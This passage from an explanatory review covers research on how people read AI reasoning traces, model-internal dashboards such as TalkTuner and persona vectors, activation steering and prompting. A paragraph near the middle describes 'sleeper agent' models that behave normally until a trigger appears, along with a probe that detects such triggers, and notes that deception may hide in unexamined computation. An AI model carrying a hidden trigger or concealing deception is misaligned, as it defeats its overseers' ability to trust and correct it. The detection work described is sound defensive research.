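
In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) tried to make long traces readable without discarding anything. They had another model divide each trace into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it. Users saw a short summary of each phase and could click through to the original text. One version arranged the phases as blocks and another as a timeline.

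Eighteen people tried the raw text and both visual versions, the blocks and the timeline, with a different problem each time. They found the visual versions easier to use, and all but one preferred a visual version to the raw text. They also wrote somewhat better summaries of the model's strategy with the visual versions and noticed how much of the trace was repetition. In a simple arithmetic problem about selling hair clips, 65% of the steps came after the first solution, when the model was checking and refining its work. But the visual versions didn't make people better at judging whether the answer was correct. Seventeen of the 18 judged correctly with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were so easy that there was almost no room for improvement, so the experiment can't show whether the displays would help with harder ones.

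### Finding the faulty step

Planting mistakes in explanations tests more directly whether people read them critically. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) did this with moral judgements. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture, a description of a situation, and an AI model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some contained a planted flaw. Participants said whether they saw a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

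| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| A step left out | 39% |
| An invented detail | 66% |
| A contradiction | 69% |

People were much worse at noticing a missing step than a visible error. Missing steps were also the most common flaw that Park and colleagues found when they examined reasoning from six models with no planted errors. Some participants may have noticed the gap but thought the missing step too obvious to mention, so they may have done slightly better than the 39% figure indicates.

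Tone also affected how often people reported an error. They did so 50% of the time when the reasoning used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and 41% of the time when it used words such as "definitely" and "obvious", though their stated trust in the system hardly changed. People who missed a planted flaw agreed with the verdict almost as often as people who had read sound reasoning. Missing the flaw may have led them to agree, but people who already agreed may also have read less carefully.

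What counts as a mistake is clearer in mathematics and logic. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and general knowledge problems in six formats, then planted a single error in some of the solutions. Fifty people looked for the errors. With ordinary step-by-step text, they identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the correct solutions. When the model wrote a plan before carrying it out, they identified the faulty step only 57.1% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 19.2% of the correct solutions. Yet more people preferred the planned format overall (26%) than the plain one (22%).

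When asked which format made errors easiest to locate, people most often chose one that splits the problem into smaller questions. They found 90.5% of the planted errors with it, but it also had the highest rate of false alarms, 20.8%. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so a handful of people account for the differences in false alarms.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this preference for plain text. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 people ten solutions each to school mathematics problems. People who read ordinary text were right 73.5% of the time about whether a solution was correct and where any error was. Three interactive displays did better:

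- text shown one step at a time, with the important numbers in colour (80.6%);
- lines resembling computer code (82.5%);
- a diagram linking each quantity to the ones calculated from it (85.6%).

People were also faster with these displays, taking 58 to 60 seconds per problem instead of 65.

The likely explanation is that the two experiments changed different things. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues rearranged each solution without changing its content, and always kept the problem and its key numbers in view so readers did not have to search for them. Lim and colleagues had the model write a new solution for each format, and a plan gives readers more text to check. Structure seems to help when it saves the reader work. However, nine out of ten solutions in the pool for the mathematics experiment contained an error, so a suspicious reader would have done well, and the results are weak evidence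 of how often readers see errors in correct solutions.

### When an answer is cheap to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify. In their main example, an AI says whether there is a way through a maze, and the user has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the user must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI draws its route, the user can follow the line in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall.

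For many problems, finding a solution may take a very long time but checking a proposed one is quick. An AI system that is often wrong can still be useful for these problems. Suppose someone who sorts pictures into 1,000 categories is right 80% of the time, and an AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let the person see whether its answer is correct. The person accepts the AI's answer in 10% of cases and does the other 90% alone, so their combined accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%, which is higher than either would achieve alone.

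Most explanations don't let people check whether an answer is right. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the highlights may accurately show what influenced the AI. But they don't show that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to say that the film was terrible. To check, the user has to read the whole review, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. Highlighting works much better for a question such as where Einstein was born, if the highlighted sentence comes from a trustworthy encyclopedia.

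Fok and Weld list 29 earlier results from studies of AI-assisted decisions. In five, the explanations let people check the AI's answer, and in all five the people and the AI together did better than either alone. They did better together in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, and it is easy to see an explanation as checkable once one knows that it helped.

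On this view, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to help with a single decision. For example, Claude's schoolbook account of how it did addition was unfaithful but easy to check. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to predict how the system will behave or find out why it goes wrong.

The argument also fits the newer experiments fairly well. Explanations did little for people judging exam problems that were too hard for them. People checking school arithmetic found most of the errors, and found more when the display saved them effort. But the exam experiment suggests the argument is a little too strong, because people who could not fully verify a solution may still have got something from its trace, if only a sense that the model was struggling.

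Users can check some questions in only one direction. If the AI's route crosses a wall, its solution is wrong, but another route might exist. The explanation may also need to cover the alternatives. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, showing the route to one exit is of little use, because the user would still have to find the shortest routes to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that drawing all three routes would help.

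Chatbots often cite sources so that people can check their answers, but a citation can persuade people who never open it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when the source gives the answer little support. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), Łajewska and Balog compared several kinds of explanation for answers based on retrieved documents. Naming the source raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions, and people did not always trust the better answer more.

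Making an answer easier to check doesn't guarantee that people will check it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface for questions about research papers that links each claim in an answer to its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. Checking still took time, and several participants made few edits to the model's text because they felt they had too little of it.

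### Which display suits which reader

The best display also depends on what the reader already knows. In the exam experiment, participants said before seeing each of the model's answers whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Those who said they knew it had to give their own answer first. The table shows how often each group judged the model's answer correctly.

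| Participant's view of the problem | Answer alone | Reasoning summary | One-sided explanation | Full trace | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the solution | 80% | 79% | 77% | 64% | 62% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47% | 52% | 61% | 62% | 64% |
| Cannot solve it | 47% | 57% | 51% | 59% | 57% |

These figures split an already small sample into three groups, so only the broad pattern deserves attention. People who knew the solution did well without any explanation because they could compare the model's answer with their own. A long trace or a list of objections may only have made them doubt themselves. Everyone else did better with some explanation than with none.

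An expert who can solve the problem probably needs only the answer and perhaps a short summary. Someone who can follow each step but would not want to do the whole calculation, such as a teacher marking homework, is likely to gain most from steps shown next to the original numbers. For someone who can't follow the steps, a trace or a two-sided explanation seems slightly better than nothing. A confident one-sided explanation is the riskiest choice for them, because it led people to accept more wrong answers than the other options did.

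Whether explanations help also depends on how often the system is wrong. If a model got 950 of 1,000 answers right, and people judged them as they did in the exam experiment, those shown arguments for and against would catch about 27 of the 50 wrong answers but reject about 307 right ones, while those shown the full trace would catch about 22 and reject about 228. In practice, people would probably reject fewer answers once they learned that the model was usually right. Still, showing an argument against every answer makes sense only when a mistake would do much more harm than a needless check, as it might with a medicine or a contract.

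The man with the swollen knee can't assess a medical argument, no matter how clearly the chatbot explains it. A link to a hospital's page on infected joints, with the relevant sentence highlighted, would probably help him more than a longer explanation, but only if he opened it.

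## Does showing users a model's internals give them more understanding or control?

A man who asks a chatbot about his swollen knee may never mention his age or income, but the way he writes may reveal them, and the advice he gets may depend on them. Researchers can often find such information in a model's activations, so a company could show it to him, though an ordinary chat window would not.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype with a panel next to the chat that shows the chatbot's internal estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Each estimate starts as "unknown" and is updated during the conversation, with a percentage for confidence. If the panel describes a user as female, the user can click an arrow to pin the setting to male, and the chatbot answers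 again.

Most tools for looking inside models are meant for specialists. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, give 11 examples of such interfaces, of which only three are for ordinary users. (Three of the paper's four authors had worked on at least one of those three.)

Showing users an attribute that researchers have read from a model helps them understand the model only if the reading is accurate, the model uses that information when it produces its answer, and the users understand the display. To gain any control, users must also be able to act on the reading.

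### Is the reading accurate?

TalkTuner reads attributes with *linear probes*. A linear probe works much like the lender's perceptron, with the model's activations as its inputs, but it turns the weighted sum *z* into a probability instead of comparing it with a threshold:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

Suppose a model had just three activations, with values 2, −1 and 0.5, and a probe for "female" had weights 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 75%. A sum of zero gives 50%, a large positive sum nearly 100%, and a large negative sum nearly 0%. The model behind TalkTuner, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, has 5,120 activations for each token at each layer.

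The probes' weights come from training on labelled examples. Chen and colleagues lacked a suitable collection of real conversations, so they used language models to generate 13,900, for example by asking for a conversation with a male user. They added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the activations at the sentence's last token. They trained the probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. Depending on the attribute, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

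Invented users may be easier to classify than real ones, because a model that has to portray a man may produce a stereotype. The researchers also tested TalkTuner on 19 people, who asked it for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the panel was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. The researchers did not ask participants about socioeconomic status. Across all turns, the panel was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

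Even the 78% is lower than the score of a panel that ignored the conversation and always displayed "adult, college-educated, female." Such a panel would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants had a college degree, at least 17 were in the panel's "adult" range of 18 to 64, and 11 were women. The probes had no information about who had volunteered, so they may still have picked up real clues, but only a test with a more varied group of users could show how well they work.

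Even when an estimate is wrong about the user, it can accurately show what the model has assumed. One man noticed that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the panel showed that it had classified him as female. Chen and colleagues saw several cases where a mistaken estimate matched the chatbot's behaviour. For someone who wants to know why the advice is odd, it matters more that the estimate reflects the model's assumptions than that it describes the user correctly, but the 78% figure doesn't measure how well it reflects those assumptions.

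*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) presents a tool that uses a model's internals to estimate the personality a system prompt will give a chatbot. Millions of people design their own chatbots, often as companions, and usually find out how one behaves only by talking to it. The tool estimates eight traits before the first message, including empathy, formality and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree).

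The tool uses a *persona vector* for each trait. To make the one for empathy, the researchers had a language model write 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has lost a job, and five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair asked for compassion and the other for detachment. They ran a small Llama model on every combination of prompt and question, which produced 400 responses, and had another model check which responses showed the intended behaviour. The persona vector, *b*, is the list of numbers they got by averaging the activations for the empathetic responses and subtracting the average for the unempathetic ones.

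To score a new system prompt, the tool takes the activations *a* at the prompt's last token and calculates how far they point in the direction of *b*:

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the bottom is the length of *b*, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If *b* were (3, 4), its length would be 5. A prompt with activations (2, 1) would score (6 + 4) / 5 = 2, and one with (−1, −0.5) would score −1, which is towards the unempathetic end. The tool then rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1, based on the most extreme prompts the researchers could generate.

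To check the scores, they had a language model write 25 system prompts per trait, each meant to express the trait at a level from 1 to 5. They then calculated *R*², the share of the variation in scores that the intended level explains.

| Trait | *R*² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 0.34 |

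The tool is weakest on hallucination, the problem many users would most like to be warned about. The same check was used to choose which layer of the model the tool reads, so the figures may make the tool look slightly better than it is. More importantly, the check compares the scores with the level the prompt was meant to express, not with how a chatbot given that prompt behaved in conversation. Short prompts also tended to get more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning.

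### Does the model use the information?

A probe can find information that plays no part in the model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, gives several reasons. The information may be left over from an earlier stage of the computation and have no effect on later layers. The probe may have learned to detect something that is only correlated with the attribute it was meant to detect. A complicated probe may also find patterns in noise.

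One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, most of its accuracy comes from its ability to fit arbitrary labels. But even a probe that passes this test shows only that the information is present in the activations. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

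One way to do this is *steering*, or adding a vector *v* to the activations, as Lindsey did with the numbers for bread:

new activations = old activations + *N* × *v*

*N* sets the strength of the change. In the three-activation example, a researcher could use the probe's weights as *v* and set *N* to −2. The activations would change from (2, −1, 0.5) to (0.4, −1.6, 1.3), and the probe's estimate that the user is female would fall from 75% to 34%. The arithmetic guarantees this fall, even if the model made no use of gender. To test whether the change affects the model's output, the researcher lets the model continue its computation from the new activations and examines the text it produces.

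For each attribute, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, once with its activations pushed towards one kind of user and once towards a contrasting kind. GPT-4 then tried to match the answers to the users, a task where guessing would be right half the time. It succeeded on 93% of the questions for gender, 97% for socioeconomic status, and 100% for age and education.

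TalkTuner uses one set of probes to estimate the user's attributes and another to control the answers. The researchers trained the control probes, which supplied the vectors in this test, on the activations at the end of the user's last message, just before the model answers. These probes read the attributes slightly less accurately than the first set but were better at changing the answers. Steering with the first set gave success rates of 80% to 93%.

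Some effects were hard to foresee. When the researchers asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they pushed the activations towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

This is good evidence that the vectors affect what the model writes, but weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, because steering may push activations further than any real user's messages would. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can affect several features at once, or work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. A vector that works on one set of prompts often works less well on related ones, and no error message appears, so a user who moved a slider might not notice that it had stopped working.

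Karny and colleagues cite earlier research in which persona vectors changed a model's behaviour, but they do not report testing whether their own vectors do so. Their chart therefore predicts behaviour from a correlation. It could still be useful, but only if someone has checked its predictions against what the model actually does.

A reading of a model's internals can be useful even if nobody knows how the model works. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. A simple probe, built without any examples of the trigger, scored a triggered prompt higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. A company could use such a probe as an alarm, which only has to go off at the right time.

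A reading of a model's internals becomes misleading when people take it for a complete account. If researchers find no sign of deception in the 30% of a model's computation they have examined, there could still be deception in the other 70%. Explanations that cover more can also turn out to be incomplete. In studies of networks trained on a kind of abstract algebra, a second team found the first team's explanation incomplete, and a third team then found both earlier explanations incomplete.

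TalkTuner's users could make a similar mistake. The panel covers four attributes, and someone who sees four correct estimates might assume that nothing else about them affects the answers. The man with the knee problem might see "adult" and "male" and not suspect that the advice depended on his spelling or on an instruction in the system prompt.

Some newer tools describe activations in sentences, which most people would find easier to read than percentages. Barez and colleagues report that these tools have a serious and common problem. The model that writes the description may reconstruct the original prompt and guess from that, without really analysing the activations.

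### Do people understand the display?

As with other explanations, people who understand a display should be able to predict what the model will do in new cases. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much more accurately people who see the explanation make these predictions than people who don't.

Karny and colleagues came close to running this test. They asked 80 American adults to design a chatbot that would give emotional support in difficult times. Participants wrote a system prompt and predicted how strongly the chatbot would show each of a set of traits. Then 42 of them saw a circular chart with a wedge for each trait, longer for stronger traits, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone then had ten minutes to chat with the chatbot and could change the prompt during that time.

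The researchers counted the two ends of each scale, such as "formal" and "casual", as separate traits, for a total of 16. They left out toxicity because the tool detected none in any prompt. Participants' average prediction differed significantly from the tool's average score on 11 of the remaining 15 traits. Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less serious, formal and sycophantic. Karny and colleagues conclude that users cannot reliably anticipate how a chatbot will behave.

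The "actual" traits in this comparison were the tool's own scores, and nobody measured how empathetic or honest the chatbots were in conversation. The comparison also relies on a rating of 8 out of 10 meaning the same as a particular score on the tool's scale, and that scale depends on the extreme prompts the researchers happened to generate. If people's empathy ratings were higher on average than the tool's scores, people may have been too optimistic, or a middling score may correspond to a very empathetic chatbot. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their coarse rating scale may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were.

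Participants' predictions look better when judged by correlation, which does not depend on how the two scales line up. For all 15 traits, people who predicted more of a trait tended to have written prompts that scored higher on it. The correlation for empathy was 0.68. So participants had a fair idea of how their chatbot would compare with other people's, at least as the tool measured it.

The study can't show whether the chart improved this understanding, because participants made predictions only before seeing it. After the chat, the researchers asked only how confident people were that they could predict unintended behaviour, and the two groups were about equally confident.

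People who had seen the chart reported more trust in their chatbot, averaging 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13 (p = 0.042). The evidence is weak for Karny and colleagues' conclusion that the chart caused this difference. The group that saw the chart had also reported slightly more trust beforehand, though that could be chance, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much their trust changed (p = 0.437). The final difference was also the only significant result among ten such comparisons. Even if the chart does raise trust, that benefits only users whose chatbots are trustworthy.

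Participants still liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. One participant had explicitly asked for honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot gave honesty little priority, and then received false information from the chatbot. The chart's warning was right in that case, but one case can't show how often such warnings are right.

TalkTuner's 19 users also found their panel interesting, and seven said it made the chatbot more transparent. Several learned for the first time that a chatbot could build a profile of them, a gain in knowledge comparable to what Facebook users got from FeedVis. But six compared the panel to the way people form impressions of each other, and one of them found this "very reassuring". The comparison could mislead them. Huang and colleagues warn that displays describing activations as what a model "believes" or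 "wants" encourage people to see intentions in statistical patterns.

### Can people act on what they see?

TalkTuner's controls taught users things that the estimates alone could not. Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by changing the settings and comparing the results:

- One asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives. When he set his socioeconomic status towards "low", the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days.
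- Another found that answers became much shorter when she or he changed the education or socioeconomic setting.
- Three got longer or more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.
- A woman asked why the chatbot had not recommended hiking once it had her down as a girl.

Ordinary users found the bias behind the shortened holiday while asking about things they cared about. The researchers had not thought to look for it.

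These discoveries both raised and lowered trust. Ten participants linked their trust to whether the panel described them correctly. But a woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male said it made her sad that the best settings didn't match who she was. She had gained some control over the answers, but only by misdescribing herself. The man who kept getting dresses, by contrast, would have been happy with a stereotyped answer if it had been the stereotype for men.

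The participants saw a steered model's behaviour, which may differ from how the chatbot responds to a user who really has little money. The traveller could check by mentioning a tight budget in some new conversations and not in others. He could have done this without TalkTuner, but he might never have thought of it. The panel may help users mainly by suggesting which experiments to try.

The companion chart offered no such controls. Users who disliked a forecast had to rewrite the system prompt, and the chart did not show which words to change. Seeing the chart had no measurable effect on what users did. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 in the other group. The two groups' final chatbots had similar trait scores, and both groups were about equally satisfied with them. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy to show a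 benefit, since most reasonable prompts produce an acceptable emotional-support chatbot. Participants in both groups also complained that ten minutes was too short.

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) tested an interface that gives users more direct control. For each writing request, DimSteer has a small language model write 30 versions and finds the directions in which the model's activations vary most across them. A second model compares the texts at the two ends of each direction and names it, for example "formality" or "vividness". The user sees up to three of these directions as sliders. Moving a slider adds the corresponding vector to the model's activations while it writes a new draft.

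Sixteen people revised five drafts with the sliders and the same five by typing instructions to the same model. Half started with the sliders and half with the instructions. The first four rows of the table show median ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Typed instructions | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success | 6 | 6 |
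| Average time per draft | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |

The sliders saved people time and effort, but did not make them feel more successful. Their main advantage may have been giving people ideas. All 16 participants agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in writing. One participant wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable, but couldn't find the word for it until they saw a slider called "dissonance".

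The experiment compared sliders with typing, so it does not show how much of this benefit came from changing the model's activations. Sliders that added a hidden instruction such as "make it more formal" to the prompt might have worked just as well. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that they did not compare DimSteer with sliders from another source. Barez and colleagues report that prompting often works better than changing a model's internals, so acting on activations does not necessarily make a control more powerful.

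The sliders also had side effects. When asked whether each one changed only what its label described, participants gave a median rating of 4.5, which was not significantly above the neutral 4. Most checked by turning on a view that highlighted changes from the original draft. *LatentGandr*, a 2026 study of ways to explore an image model, reports a similar problem. Several users found a slider harder to interpret when it altered more than one feature at once. Writers and artists can see the whole result and undo a change they dislike, but someone who adjusts a slider for "honesty" can't see as easily what else has changed.

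### Who controls the display?

Even when a display is accurate and easy to use, the company may still make the important decisions. In *Disclosure and Dissolution*, a short essay for a workshop on AI and the arts, Matthews (2026) argues that explainability is a question of power: who gets to understand a system, on whose terms and in whose interests. For example, making a model's behaviour clear to an artist does not help people whom an army targets using the same technology.

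The argument also applies to less extreme cases. A TalkTuner user can correct an estimate of their age, but cannot decide what the company stores, what the system prompt contains, or whether the company keeps the panel. The company can also run the probes without showing anyone the results. Seven of the 19 participants worried about their privacy, and some feared that companies would use the estimates for targeted advertising. Huang and colleagues share this concern, and note that language models can already infer details such as location and income from innocuous text. A more detailed display would require more detailed estimates, which the company could use for its own purposes.

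The objection is right that a display does not take power away from the provider. But a company can use the probes without a display, and then only the company knows what they reveal. One participant said that if the chatbot was going to have a picture of her anyway, she would rather see it and be able to adjust it. A display can also give people grounds for a complaint. The woman who got better answers as a man could show that comparison to the company, a journalist or a regulator, whereas without the panel she would have had only a mediocre answer and no reason to suspect anything. Matthews also sees a role for interface design, calling such approaches "necessary but insufficient".

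How much a display can help users also depends on who can build it. TalkTuner, the companion chart and DimSteer all run on models with published weights, so researchers could build them without the developers' help. All three models are small, and methods that trace a computation in more detail than a probe take a lot of computing time. Barez and colleagues note that one such method can take thousands of processor hours for a model with nine billion parameters. If a chatbot's weights are secret, only the company, or someone it gives access to, could build such a panel. If the panel showed "adult, 90%", the man with the knee could not tell whether the figure came from the model answering him unless an independent auditor had checked.

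## How well can users steer a language model without knowing how it works?

Most people can't adjust a chatbot's activations directly, so they steer it by changing what they type. The text given to a model is called a *prompt*, and prompting means writing one, reading the output, and revising the prompt until the output is good enough. A new prompt changes the model's activations, which the user never sees, but not its weights. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, describes language models as "cajoled, not programmed", because small details of a prompt can make a large difference for no obvious reason.

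People can steer a language model this way without knowing how it works, much as they find the right temperature in an unfamiliar shower. They need a goal, a way to tell whether they are getting closer to it, and enough tries. The man with the swollen knee has all three when he wants a shorter answer without Latin, but he can't tell whether he is getting closer when he wants a more accurate one.

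### Copying a picture in ten tries

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured effective control by asking each of 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture by describing it to an image generator. Participants had at least ten tries. A program scored how closely each result resembled the target, and the best fifth of participants earned a bonus. The researchers randomly gave some people DALL-E 2, an older OpenAI model, and others the newer DALL-E 3, without telling them which they had.

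People with the newer model got about a fifth of a standard deviation closer to the target. The researchers later ran each group's prompts on both models to find out how much of this difference was due to the users.

| Who wrote the prompts | Model that drew the pictures | Gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 |
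| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (could be chance) |

About half the improvement came from the better model and half from the prompts people wrote for it. DALL-E 3 users wrote 24% longer prompts and more often built on their previous attempt. They seem to have learned from the pictures alone that extra detail helped. The gain from prompts is less certain than the gain from the model (p = 0.024), but it did not seem to depend on users' skill.

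A third group used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, not knowing that GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before the image model received it. They scored only 0.0069 higher than the DALL-E 2 users, so the rewriting removed 58% of the newer model's advantage. GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning, which might please someone with no particular picture in mind but hinders someone trying to copy one. Like everyone else, people in this group could look at their results and revise their prompts, but the image model might never receive the words they changed.

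### How beginners go wrong

Instructions for a chatbot are hard to judge because they may work in one conversation and fail in the next. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked people who were not AI experts to design a chatbot by writing prompts. According to a summary on the website Chuniversiteit, everyone got the chatbot to do at least some of what they wanted, but they tried to fix errors without fully understanding them and had much more trouble judging whether a fix would keep working. Nobody used the design tool's feature for testing prompts systematically. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found that the two main barriers were people's expectation that instructions would work as they do between humans and their tendency to generalise too readily.

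A short lesson on writing prompts may help users, though it seems to raise their confidence more than their skill. In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) randomly assigned sessions of engineering students to a 45-minute lesson on either writing prompts for code or reading code. Before and after the lesson, students saw examples of what a program should do and wrote prompts to make a language model produce it. Automatic tests checked the resulting programs. The analysis covered 55 students.

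| Average change, in percentage points | Prompting lesson | Code-reading lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | +10.8 | +1.1 |
| Confidence | +35.4 | +21.9 |

The difference in test scores was less than one problem out of eight and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), while the difference in confidence was significant (p = 0.029). Students who had no prompting lesson hardly improved at the task but felt far more capable. Some of that confidence may have been justified, because the confidence questions also covered judging a model's output, which a lesson on reading code could help with.

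It isn't clear how much a technical background helps. *Prompt Coach* (2026) found almost no correlation (r = 0.11) between software developers' years of experience and the quality of their prompts, as graded by a language model against a list of desirable qualities. Tran and colleagues instead checked whether students' prompts produced working programs, and found that students with more programming experience did better.

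### Which advice works

Users are often advised to be polite to a model, assign it a role, or ask it to think step by step. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested some of this advice on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They asked each model 198 hard science questions, repeating each question 100 times per wording. One wording began with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question".

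Politeness made almost no difference on average. The share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly on all 100 attempts was the same with either wording. The main exception was GPT-4o mini, which got somewhat more questions right on most attempts when the researchers said "please". On individual questions, however, the wording could matter a lot, and nobody knows why. One wording scored 61 percentage points higher than the other on one question and 63 points lower on another.

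Telling the models how to format their answers had a more consistent effect. The share of questions answered correctly on every attempt rose by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini, but the share answered correctly on most attempts did not change significantly. The instruction seems to have made the models more consistent without helping them solve more problems.

The man's "think like a doctor" assigns the model a role. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 questions on subjects including medicine, law and finance, with and without such roles. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Telling the model it was an expert left accuracy at 4.05, raised depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82, and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72, so the man might get a more thorough answer that is harder to follow.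 Medical answers improved slightly overall, from 4.39 to 4.46, when software picked the most suitable specialist for each question. However, no doctor checked the scores, and a language model may score jargon as expertise.

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested expert roles on 27 tasks that a program could mark. The role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Adding irrelevant details, such as telling the model that its name was Gustavo or its favourite colour was green, lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in one case. The researchers reported results for the worst name or colour in each task, so a typical one would do less harm.

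### Do newer models need less skill?

*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared three older models with a newer one from the same family. The models wrote short programs for 195 tasks, three times with each kind of prompt. The table shows the average number of tasks each model solved.

| Model | Plain request | Two worked examples | "Step by step" | "Step by step" with right and wrong examples |
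|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 | 90 | 81 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 85 | 81 | 90 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72 | 68 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73 | 74 | 72 | 77 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 75 | 74 | 72 |
| Mistral Large | 79 | 89 | 76 | 89 |

Worked examples helped five of the six models, though one of them only slightly. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only Mistral 7B. Rudyk and colleagues conclude that newer GPT models gain less from prompting techniques, while newer Qwen models still benefit. The conclusion about GPT models holds for plain worked examples, which helped GPT-3.5 Turbo solve about eight more tasks and GPT-4o about two more. But seeing right and wrong examples together helped GPT-4o solve about eight more tasks, a slightly larger gain than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The Mistral models differ too much in size for their results to show much about the effect of age. Differences of two or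 three tasks could be due to chance.

A prompting technique can also start to do harm. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, gave models school mathematics problems with strict rules, including one against using outside common sense. In one problem, a host has invited 16 people and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. When asked only to think step by step, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice and answered nine bags. With the rules, it correctly answered 12.

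GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 problems with the rules and 93 with the simple request. GPT-5 did worse with the rules, solving 94.0% of 1,317 problems, down from 96.4% with the simple request. Khan thinks the rules made GPT-5 take the problems too literally. The evidence that the rules hurt GPT-5 is stronger than the evidence that they helped GPT-4o, because GPT-5 missed about 31 more problems with them, while GPT-4o's gain of four problems could easily be chance.

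Most of these models are now old. Today's leading models usually work through a problem before answering, so asking them to do so probably adds little. Rudyk and colleagues cite earlier research in which such models often did as well or better with simple instructions. But users still have to tell even a better model what they want, unless the context makes it clear.

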